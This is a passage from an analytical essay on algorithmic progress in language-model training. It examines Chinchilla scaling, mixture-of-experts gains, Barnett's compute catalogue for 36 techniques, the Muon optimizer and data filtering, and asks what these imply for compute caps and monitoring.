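- Every model had processed about half a million tokens between parameter adjustments, so the smallest made only a few hundred adjustments. Choosing this number and the learning rate separately for each size brought the exponent to 0.50.

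Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the schedule on which the learning rate falls during training. In Porian and colleagues' tests, correcting that schedule lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The three larger errors all affected small models most, which made it look as if small models needed more text than they did. The best model size therefore seemed to start low and rise quickly, which made the fitted line too steep.

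### The size of the gain

Kaplan's rule does little harm at the sizes where Kaplan and colleagues tested it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate its cost at larger sizes by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula is correct. Putting round numbers into their equations gives these results:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model size under Kaplan's rule | Best model size | Compute-equivalent gain |
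|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 270 million | 230 million | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.4 billion | 640 million | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 7.7 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 41 billion | 5.2 billion | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 220 billion | 15 billion | 7 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.2 trillion | 41 billion | 18 |

The two rules give almost the same model at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching gains nothing there. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Kaplan's rule makes the model more than twice the optimal size but wastes only a sixth of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near its lowest point. The waste becomes serious only when the model is many times too large.

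The upper rows probably overstate what developers gained in practice. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues read Kaplan's rule as recommending 4.7 billion parameters, not 7.7 billion, and the same loss formula then gives a gain of only about 1.3. Developers also did not follow the rule exactly. For Gopher's training compute, the rule would have recommended roughly 700 billion parameters, which implies a gain of about 13, but the formula gives a gain of about 4 for Gopher's actual size and data. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear which recipe the developers used.

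### Could a small laboratory have found it?

A team limited to runs of 10²⁰ FLOP would have had little reason to look for the saving, which was about 20 percent at most at that scale. A slightly better learning rate could easily hide a difference that small. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' argument for the discovery claim.

Porian and colleagues' work weakens this argument. None of their 900 or so runs used more than about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the gain is close to zero. They still recovered the right exponent, because the best model size changes measurably with compute even where choosing the wrong size makes almost no difference. Their runs together used at most 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 100 of the chips described above could deliver in under six days. Researchers with a small cluster could therefore have found the correct rule, provided they measured how the best size changes rather than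 how much compute the rule saved.

They also knew the published exponent in advance, and each correction brought them closer to it. Without that target, they might have stopped at 0.71 or 0.60, and would then have had to trust an extrapolation over more than four orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curve in their own results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from larger ones. A large training run would have settled the question, but few laboratories could afford one.

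Large clusters did not protect developers from the mistake either. OpenAI had far more compute than Kaplan's experiments used, and the best-funded developers still trained oversized models for about two years. If DeepMind had kept its result secret, it could have had a severalfold advantage over rivals with the same number of chips. An outside observer would have had little evidence of this, since Gopher and Chinchilla used almost the same amount of compute.

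Once the rule was published, a developer could adopt it by changing the planned size of its model and the amount of training text. The rule requires more text, almost five times as much for Chinchilla as for Gopher, but the smaller model takes up less memory and costs less to run. A rival with a small cluster benefited little from the published rule, because it brings only a small gain to any developer at that scale.

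### How a mixture-of-experts model works

A Transformer alternates self-attention with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold most of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic. In an ordinary, dense Transformer, every token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many separate sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token through only a few:

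1. A small router network gives every expert a score for the token.
2. The layer picks the experts with the highest scores, for example 4 out of 64.
3. Those experts process the token, and the rest do no work on it.
4. The layer adds the experts' outputs together, usually weighted by their scores, and passes the result on.

The model can therefore have many more parameters without needing more arithmetic per token. The compute of a training run depends on the model's active parameters, the ones that process any given token, rather than its total parameters. Developers add a penalty during training that spreads tokens across the experts, since otherwise the router may overuse a few of them.

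*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) traces the use of mixture of experts in language models to a 2017 design that placed experts between LSTM layers. Mixture of experts is now a dominant design for large language models, and DeepSeek-V3 uses it.

### Does the gain grow with scale?

Researchers disagree about whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models shrinks, stays constant or grows with scale. A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues found that it shrinks as models grow and that dense models eventually perform better. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant gain of 2, taken from the literature rather than their own experiments. Forethought objects that this is the largest gain Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale, and cites two papers in which it grows with compute. Both papers report what Forethought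 attributes to them, but one figure has much better support than the other.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares mixture-of-experts models with dense ones trained with between 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It covers over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. The gain from mixture-of-experts increased with training compute and with the share of experts that each token skips. For a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts per token, the paper's fitted formula gives a gain of about 2.7 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 4.3 at 10²⁰ and 7 at 10²². These FLOP figures include only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and not the backward pass, which calculates the parameter adjustments, so 10²² FLOP here is about 3 × 10²² by the usual count.

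They then tested the predicted sevenfold saving in compute by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This is only one pair of models, and Ant Group was developing the mixture-of-experts model as a pilot for its own product line. But the prediction came before the test, and the test was at a realistic scale.

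From over 100 experiments, Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the advantage exceeds 40 times at around 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, because their largest mixture-of-experts run used only about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

### Why the estimates disagree

The shrinking gain probably comes from the design of the 2022 experiments. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens and kept the experts the same size as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Krajewski and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models need longer training to become competitive but then improve faster. Training on a fixed amount of text therefore holds back the larger mixture-of-experts models. Hoffmann and colleagues had already made a similar criticism, comparing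 the fixed token count to Kaplan's. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) also notes that Clark and colleagues' formula leaves out the amount of data and the size of the experts.

The constant gain of 2 may be fair for older designs. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 model with 2.8 billion active parameters that performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, a ratio of 2.5. Later developers used more and smaller experts and activated a smaller share of them. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and concede that newer recipes, including those that add experts as models grow, may depend on scale.

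The two papers that find a growing gain also differ on its size and on how small experts should be. At 10²⁰ FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 and Tian and colleagues about 4. Converting the second estimate to the usual way of counting FLOP makes it slightly smaller, so the counting method does not explain the gap. In Krajewski and colleagues' formula, smaller experts are better until the compute used for routing outweighs the benefit, while Tian and colleagues find that the loss itself gets worse when experts are too small.

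Loss falls so slowly with compute that small errors in loss can produce gaps of this kind. In Krajewski and colleagues' fit for dense models, the removable part of the loss falls roughly as *C*^−0.063 when the developer divides compute well. A 5 percent error in that part of the loss therefore changes the estimated compute by more than a factor of 2, so a slightly undertuned dense model could double the apparent gain from using experts. The most trustworthy available figure is a gain of around 7 at 10²² FLOP, because it is the only one that Tian and colleagues or Krajewski and colleagues tested directly at that scale.

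Forethought is therefore probably right that the gain from mixture-of-experts models depends on scale, but the gain grows slowly. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 1.26 in Tian and colleagues' formula and by about 1.15 in Krajewski and colleagues' estimates. The corresponding figure for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 2.4. A developer limited to 10²⁰ FLOP would get more than half of the gain available at 10²². Mixture-of-experts models therefore support the payoff claim much less than Chinchilla scaling does, because the gain from Chinchilla scaling is close to nothing at 10²⁰ FLOP.

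### What mixture-of-experts models imply for discovery

A small laboratory could see that mixture-of-experts models save compute, but it could easily misjudge how the saving changes with model size. Finding the right trend requires varying the size of the model, the amount of training text and the size of the experts together, which takes many more runs than varying one of them. A team short of compute therefore has a reason to hold some of these constant, and the 2022 result shows how misleading that can be.

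Doing it properly still took only a modest amount of compute. Krajewski and colleagues worked mainly at the University of Warsaw and a Polish research institute. In less than two days, 100 of the chips described above could complete a hundred runs as large as their largest. Their estimate of the size of the gain may be badly off, but Tian and colleagues later confirmed its direction at larger scale.

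Other developers can now copy the recipe from published papers. Tian and colleagues recommend activating about 3 percent of the experts, making each one about a sixth as wide as the model, and adding one shared expert that processes every token. Krajewski and colleagues released their code. A developer who copies these choices still has to balance the load across experts and store many more parameters. Ant Group's pilot model has almost three times as many as the dense model it matched. Very small experts can also take longer to train than one would expect from their FLOP count. On Nvidia's A100 chips, Krajewski and colleagues got the best loss for a given training time by splitting each standard expert into 8, because with 16 the routing overhead outweighed the gain.

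Those drawbacks are small compared with a sevenfold saving in compute, and they do not make the run easier to detect. An analyst who knew the FLOP count of Ant Group's pilot run but assumed a dense model would have underestimated its dense-equivalent compute by a factor of about 7.

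## Thirty-six techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the Muon optimizer

The Transformer, Chinchilla scaling and mixture-of-experts models are famous, so they may not be typical. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 techniques used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each one. About half took less compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

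### How Barnett built the catalogue

Barnett included a technique only if a developer had used it, regardless of how often it was cited. Llama 3 builds on two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 on DeepSeek-V2, so he searched the reports on all five. His list covers network designs, ways of preparing text, scaling laws, and methods for splitting a model across many chips.

For each technique, he used the original paper to add up the compute of every model trained for it, including those trained only to measure what a single component contributed. Some researchers gave him figures directly. He also recorded hardware capacity, the combined peak speed of the chips, in TFLOP/s (trillions of FLOP per second). He counts Nvidia's H100 as about 1,000 TFLOP/s, though 500 is more realistic for long runs because chips rarely sustain their peak speed.

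| Technique | Year | Total FLOP | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits rare words into pieces | 2015 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 329 |
| ZeRO, which divides training data structures among chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
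| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

The Transformer's inventors trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the peak speed of a single H100. Their experiments used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, less than twice what the larger of their two main translation models used. One modern chip that sustains 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second could repeat them all in under a day.

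Nine of the 36 techniques used negligible FLOP. Most of these perform the same arithmetic more efficiently, so researchers could check that the results were as good without training a whole model. They still needed enough chips to test the method at its intended scale, even if only for a few steps. One method for splitting models across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Among techniques with non-negligible FLOP, total FLOP use grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

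### What a cap on compute would have blocked

Barnett then asks how many of the techniques researchers could have developed under a legal limit on compute. He considers limits on total FLOP, such as 10²¹ FLOP per month, and limits on how many chips a person or company may use. For each limit, he counts the techniques whose recorded compute falls below it. Either a limit at GPT-2's training compute or a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them.

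He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also infers that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably already have enough hardware. These conclusions conflict with the discovery claim.

His own data suggest a less comfortable conclusion for recent work. GPT-2's training took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and sorting the catalogue by date gives this result:

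| Date of technique | Number in catalogue | Number below 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The average of about half therefore combines an early period in which almost every technique took little compute with a recent one in which none did. But the 2024 techniques may not have needed as much compute as they used. DeepSeek developed five of the eight and had reason to test them thoroughly because it planned to use them in its own models. Two of the eight are new tests of ideas that appear elsewhere in the catalogue. Developers with more chips tend to run bigger tests, whether or not smaller ones would have been enough.

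Another weakness of the result for the eight-H100 limit is that Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 techniques. Of those 23, 13 or 14 (about 60 percent) fall within the limit. Of the 13 techniques without figures, 12 used more FLOP than GPT-2's training run, so many probably ran on larger clusters. If all 12 did, the limit would have allowed only about 40 percent of the 36 techniques.

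On the other hand, researchers with a limited number of chips can still run them for longer. Eight H100s that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second can match GPT-2's entire training compute in six days. In a year they can perform about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the recorded total for about 30 of the 36 techniques. Some of those techniques need many chips at once, and a researcher who waits a year for each result will fall behind one who waits a week. Still, the limit would delay much of this work without preventing it.

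If the growth continues, Barnett expects the median technique in 2028 to use about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might then slow progress. But those levels are still 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025, so a government that monitored only frontier-sized runs would miss the typical research project.

### What the catalogue leaves out

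The recorded figures cover only experiments in published papers. Researchers also run failed trials and early explorations, and Barnett has no data on how much compute these take. As a rough sensitivity test, multiplying every project's recorded compute by ten would reduce the number of techniques below GPT-2's training compute from 21 to 15, and multiplying it by a hundred would reduce the number to 12. Nine of those 12 are the techniques with negligible FLOP, so in that case the cap would block almost everything that required training models.

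The catalogue also leaves out later tests at larger scale. Barnett's total for Chinchilla scaling, for example, is much smaller than the compute used to train Chinchilla, so it cannot include that run. The catalogue also doesn't count earlier research that a technique builds on, or anything that companies such as OpenAI and Google have kept secret. Secret techniques matter most to the argument about a hidden breakthrough, and they may have used far more compute than published ones.

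Other omissions make the discovery claim look stronger than it is. The researchers were not trying to save compute, so they could probably have managed with less. Porian and colleagues recovered the Chinchilla exponent with less than a quarter of the compute that Barnett records for the original work, though they had the published result to guide them. Barnett expects researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of methods.

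Barnett also gives all 36 techniques equal weight, regardless of the size of their gains. Gundlach and colleagues credit the Transformer with a far larger gain than Chinchilla scaling, but the published Chinchilla experiments used about 2,600 times more compute than the published Transformer experiments.

The published experiments for all 36 techniques used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which 1,000 of the chips described above could perform in five weeks. Companies developed 15 of the 21 techniques whose experiments used less compute than training GPT-2, although many universities had enough compute to run the same experiments. Skilled people and a pressing reason to solve the problem probably mattered more than chips in making these discoveries.

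### What an optimizer does

Neither Llama 3 nor DeepSeek-V3 used Muon, the most successful recent challenger to AdamW, so it provides a separate test of Barnett's finding.

After a model processes a batch of text, the training software calculates a gradient, a number for each parameter that shows how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns these gradients into changes to the parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient *g* and one of the gradient's square:

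*m* = β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* = β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

It then changes the parameter in proportion to −*m*/(√*v* + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* keeps the changes similar in size for parameters with large and small gradients. AdamW also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay).

AdamW treats each parameter separately, but most of a Transformer's parameters work together in matrices, grids of numbers that transform one list of numbers into another. Muon uses this structure by keeping a running total *M* of each matrix's gradients, in which older gradients gradually fade. It splits *M* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* describe separate directions of change and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon then discards the strengths and updates the matrix with *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same weight. According to *Muon is Scalable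 for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), this prevents the model from learning along only a few dominant directions.

Muon does not calculate *U* and *V* exactly. Instead, it scales *M* down and repeatedly applies a formula that changes each strength *s* to

3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵

Suppose a matrix has two directions with strengths of 0.995 and 0.1. After two rounds the strengths are 1.11 and 0.99, and after five both are about 0.7, so the two directions have about equal influence on the update. The rounds involve only multiplying and adding matrices, which AI chips do quickly.

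The idea goes back to Shampoo, an earlier optimizer that keeps running averages describing how the rows and columns of a gradient matrix vary together. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) shows that switching off this averaging gives exactly Muon's update. A researcher who knew the theory could therefore have reached Muon with very few experiments, but would still have needed some to learn that it was worth using.

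### A speed contest on eight chips

Muon gained attention through a public contest. *Modded-NanoGPT*, an online code repository, hosts a competition to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100s. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. The repository's record table shows that Muon cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9 on 4 October 2024.

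Its inventors, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), report in *Muon* that it improved the speed record 1.35-fold. They also report a new speed record in image recognition and a model that matched the largest GPT-2 for $175 of compute. They designed Muon to update only the matrices in a network's hidden layers, with AdamW or a similar optimizer handling the rest.

These experiments used very little compute. One later record run trained a 124-million-parameter model on 2.67 billion tokens in under 20 minutes, using about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that speed, one eight-chip machine could complete a thousand runs in two weeks, using about as much compute as GPT-2's training run. Nobody has published how many runs the inventors needed, but even a thousand would have fitted within both limits that Barnett tests.

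The contest also provides some protection against weak baselines, which often make a new optimizer look better than it is. Anyone can run the code, and rivals have a strong incentive to improve the old method. But the contest rewards tricks that suit one small model on one machine, and most of them may not help elsewhere. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. That is a 19-fold speedup from the start, but a frontier developer might get a much smaller one.

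AI systems can now do part of this search. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had coding agents run about 10,000 contest experiments. The agents were good at comparing optimizers, tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and relied on records set by humans for further progress. If each run took 2 minutes 20 seconds, the record time, one eight-chip machine could finish all 10,000 in about 16 days.

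### What Moonshot had to change

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, began adapting Muon for large models soon after the contest results. Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked there, found that Muon's advantage shrank when they trained larger models on more text. Some parameters grew beyond the range that the chips' compact number format could represent precisely.

The solution was to add the weight decay that AdamW already had. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The original Muon learned faster at first, but its advantage later shrank, and the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW.

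They also found that Muon's updates were too small for some matrices and too large for others. For a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns, the typical change to each number is 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so a matrix whose longer side is 6,144 gets changes half as large as one whose longer side is 1,536. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by √max(*A*, *B*) to cancel this effect, then by 0.2 to match the usual size of AdamW's updates. Developers could then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW.

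The remaining problem was spreading the work across chips. AdamW can update each parameter on whichever chip stores it, but Muon needs the whole matrix. Moonshot's software gathers the pieces, calculates the full update and keeps only the part that each chip needs. Liu and colleagues report that this usually adds no noticeable delay. *Dion* (2025) argues that the method is less suited to much larger runs, because many chips repeat the same calculations. For a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, it calculates that Muon would be limited by computation even if communication between chips took no time.

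With these changes, Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Another problem appeared in a much larger model. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a test with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active, some of the scores that self-attention uses to compare tokens quickly exceeded 1,000. Scores that large often cause sudden jumps in the loss and can ruin a training run.

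Normalising the numbers behind the scores is a common remedy, but it did not work with the type of attention Moonshot had chosen. Moonshot instead checks the highest score in each part of the attention layers after every update and, if it exceeds 100, scales down the parameters that produced it. Moonshot used this method to train Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a jump in the loss.

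### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues compared Muon with AdamW on five dense models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They tuned AdamW's settings by trying many combinations, then used the same settings for Muon. Muon needed about 52 percent as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss, a 1.9-fold efficiency gain.

The fitted curves behind this result suggest that the gain shrinks slightly with scale. Muon's loss falls as *C*^−0.052 and AdamW's as *C*^−0.054, so by the method used for the Transformer, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 0.92. Because the published exponents are rounded, this factor could be anywhere from 0.88 to 0.96. The curves also leave out the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, so this is only a rough indication. If this holds, Muon's gain is largest in small runs, whereas the Transformer's grows with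 compute.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much stronger decline. They carefully tuned and tested ten optimizers on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times faster than AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times faster on the largest. Rankings could also reverse before the end of training, so early results can be misleading. Their model sizes overlap with Liu and colleagues', so scale alone cannot explain why one study found a gain of 1.1 and the other nearly 2. Differences in tuning and in the versions of Muon are plausible reasons, but neither study establishes the cause.

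Evidence from larger models supports a real but uncertain gain from Muon. Liu and colleagues trained a second copy of Moonlight with AdamW and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored 37.2 against 29.3 on HumanEval, a programming test, and 19.8 against 16.1 on the MATH test. The scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, were almost identical, at 60.4 and 60.2, and the AdamW version did better on a test of difficult reasoning.

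An outsider could easily give Muon too much credit for Moonlight's performance. At about the same number of tokens, a DeepSeek model with the same design scored 53.3 on MMLU, 7.1 points below Moonlight. But Moonshot's AdamW version also beat the DeepSeek model, by 6.9 points, so Muon accounts for only 0.2 points of Moonlight's lead. Better data or other training choices must explain most of the gap.

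Khona and colleagues at Nvidia compared optimizers by training models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on trillions of tokens. Muon and SOAP, a relative of Shampoo, consistently beat AdamW. The difference was clearest with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW's results got worse while the other two held up. Developers with many chips want large batches because the chips can process more text in parallel between updates. Muon may therefore help large clusters in a way that the small-scale comparisons miss, although the benefit is using more chips at once rather than needing fewer FLOP.

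By 2026 Muon had become a standard tool. PyTorch, which many researchers use to build neural networks, includes it with a choice between Jordan's original scaling and Moonshot's. NVIDIA supports it for large-scale training and names Kimi K2 and GLM-5, another leading open model, among the models trained with it. Khona and colleagues list ten published variants. Leading developers of closed models rarely disclose their optimizers, so outsiders can't tell how widely they have adopted it.

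### First discovery and proof at scale

The discovery claim combines finding a method with proving that it works in large models. For Muon, the compute involved was very different:

| Step | Approximate FLOP | Time on eight H100s, ignoring memory limits |
|---|---|---|
| One run in the speed contest | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Under 20 minutes in practice |
| One test of weight decay | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 days |
| The ten runs comparing Muon with AdamW at five sizes | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4 days |
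| Moonlight | 8 × 10²² | 7 months |
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 24 years |

Finding Muon took very little compute. The Transformer's published experiments were also small, and its gain was much larger than Muon's. Both cases count against the claim that finding good methods requires a lot of compute, but both are successes. Wen and colleagues found that many other optimizers looked good in small tests and then disappointed, and a researcher with eight chips may be unable to tell a real gain from a false one.

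The contest models were too small to show that training with Muon would make a model's parameters grow out of range and its attention scores explode. But Moonshot tested its main corrections in runs of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP or less, and only the attention problem required a substantially larger model to detect.

Much of the proof also cost Moonshot nothing extra, because it wanted to train Kimi K2 anyway. Using a new method in such a run adds risk, since a failure could waste months of work on thousands of chips. A cautious developer will pay for intermediate tests to reduce that risk, and those tests are part of AI companies' much larger research spending.

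A rival only needs to show that a method works at the scale where it intends to use it. A rival with a small cluster can test a new optimizer there and start using it at once. It would need frontier-scale tests only to train a frontier-scale model, and by then it would already have the large cluster that compute monitoring is meant to detect.

An observer waiting for large tests would therefore have little warning. Moonshot published its report on Kimi K2 less than ten months after Muon entered the speed contest. If Muon's inventors and Moonshot had kept the method secret, the Kimi K2 run would have been the first sign big enough to attract attention, and its size would not have revealed the new optimizer.

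## Better training data, 2019 to 2025

Better data is one likely reason Moonshot's model outscored a DeepSeek model of the same design. Data work gets less attention than new network designs and optimizers, but it also counts as algorithmic progress.

### From web pages to training text

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of website snapshots collected since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, turned 96 of these snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of text. The team tested each processing step by training otherwise identical models on text prepared with and without that step.

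The team first extracted the text from the raw web pages. Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these keep too many menus and other clutter, and models trained on them scored lower. The team then used simple rules to remove adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

The next step was to remove near-copies. The software splits each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. If two documents have a fraction *s* of their sequences in common, each fingerprint matches with probability *s*. The software treats the documents as duplicates if all 8 fingerprints in any group match, which happens with probability

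1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This is about 5 percent for documents that are half alike, 77 percent for documents that are three-quarters alike, and almost 100 percent for documents that are nine-tenths alike.

Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models than removing them across all 96 snapshots, which the team had expected to work best. Removing them across all snapshots left only 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models. In the oldest snapshot, the text that remained after this was worse than the text the software had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

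Many developers then filter with a trained classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes training the classifier to tell ordinary web text from a small set of high-quality text, scoring every document with it, and keeping only the highest-scoring ones. Penedo and colleagues used a classifier to select 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text, and models trained on it did far better on MMLU and on school science questions.

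Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to include and how often to repeat it. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens drawn from the same filtered dataset. A model trained on a random sample scored 42.2 on MMLU, while one trained with the same number of FLOP on the documents ranked highest for quality scored 46.0.

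### The argument that most progress is data progress

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that required compute falls tenfold each year and suggests that most of the fall comes from better data. He credits the AI researcher Beren Millidge with making the best case for this view, in 2025.

Millidge thinks forecasters go wrong by dividing progress into compute and "algorithms," and crediting algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain. He would count data separately. His main example is Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He says it has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to training text that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks developers test. He expects Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, where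 nobody measures performance.

This is his judgement from experience, and he gives no detailed evidence for it. Ho finds it plausible but isn't sure it fits the data, since some studies that try to exclude models trained on synthetic text or on another model's outputs still find very fast progress.

A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points the same way. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost. By the essay's guess, cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, software that keeps chips busier 2.5, and better data 8. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP, by a combined factor of 40. That fits the training time, since three hours on eight H100s, at the realistic speed used earlier, is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or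 about 46 times less than GPT-2. The split between data and algorithms is still a guess.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from. An experiment published in September 2026 did roughly this. It took seven open recipes for building and training a model, one for each year from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2025 (OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI), and tested each on seven public corpora from the same years. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, consists of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, relies on much more elaborate filtering of the whole web.

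The experimenters trained all 49 pairings with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and some of them with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They adjusted model size to each budget and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one gave 3.7.

Together, the two improvements gave savings of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The separate savings multiply to 44 times, so they overlap heavily, as they did when Gundlach and colleagues combined improvements to the Transformer. This seems to conflict with the experimenters' description of the two gains as mostly independent. They base that description on the test scores, where adding separate effects for the recipe and the corpus explains 88 percent of the variation.

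They acknowledge that they tuned little besides the learning rate, so the true uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars. They also note that the figures for two entries, a 2022 recipe and a corpus called the Pile, rely on extrapolation. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions are about everyday matters. A dataset's measured quality therefore depends partly on how closely it resembles the tests.

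The biggest problem with the comparison is its small scale. A single H100 could complete the largest run in under six hours. Many changes to model design since 2019 were meant to keep very large runs stable, and runs this small cannot show that benefit, so the comparison understates the value of the recipes.

It may also understate the value of better data, because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP should use about 7 billion tokens, and a run of 10²³ FLOP should use about 1.1 trillion. For the larger run, a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it some 120 times. Collecting more text therefore becomes more valuable as runs grow, even if selecting the best text becomes less valuable.

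### Does filtering still help in large runs?

A small model has limited capacity and benefits from training only on good text, but a large one may have the capacity to learn from nearly all text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested how far this holds by comparing raw Common Crawl text with five filtered versions of it. They could not train on the whole archive, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many passes.

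Training on the raw text gave the worst results with little compute and the best with enough. On the smallest sample, models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on raw text than on any filtered version, including one that kept only 2.1 percent of the tokens. Large models even gained from extra documents with the words in random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about Paris being the capital of France that the two names are related.

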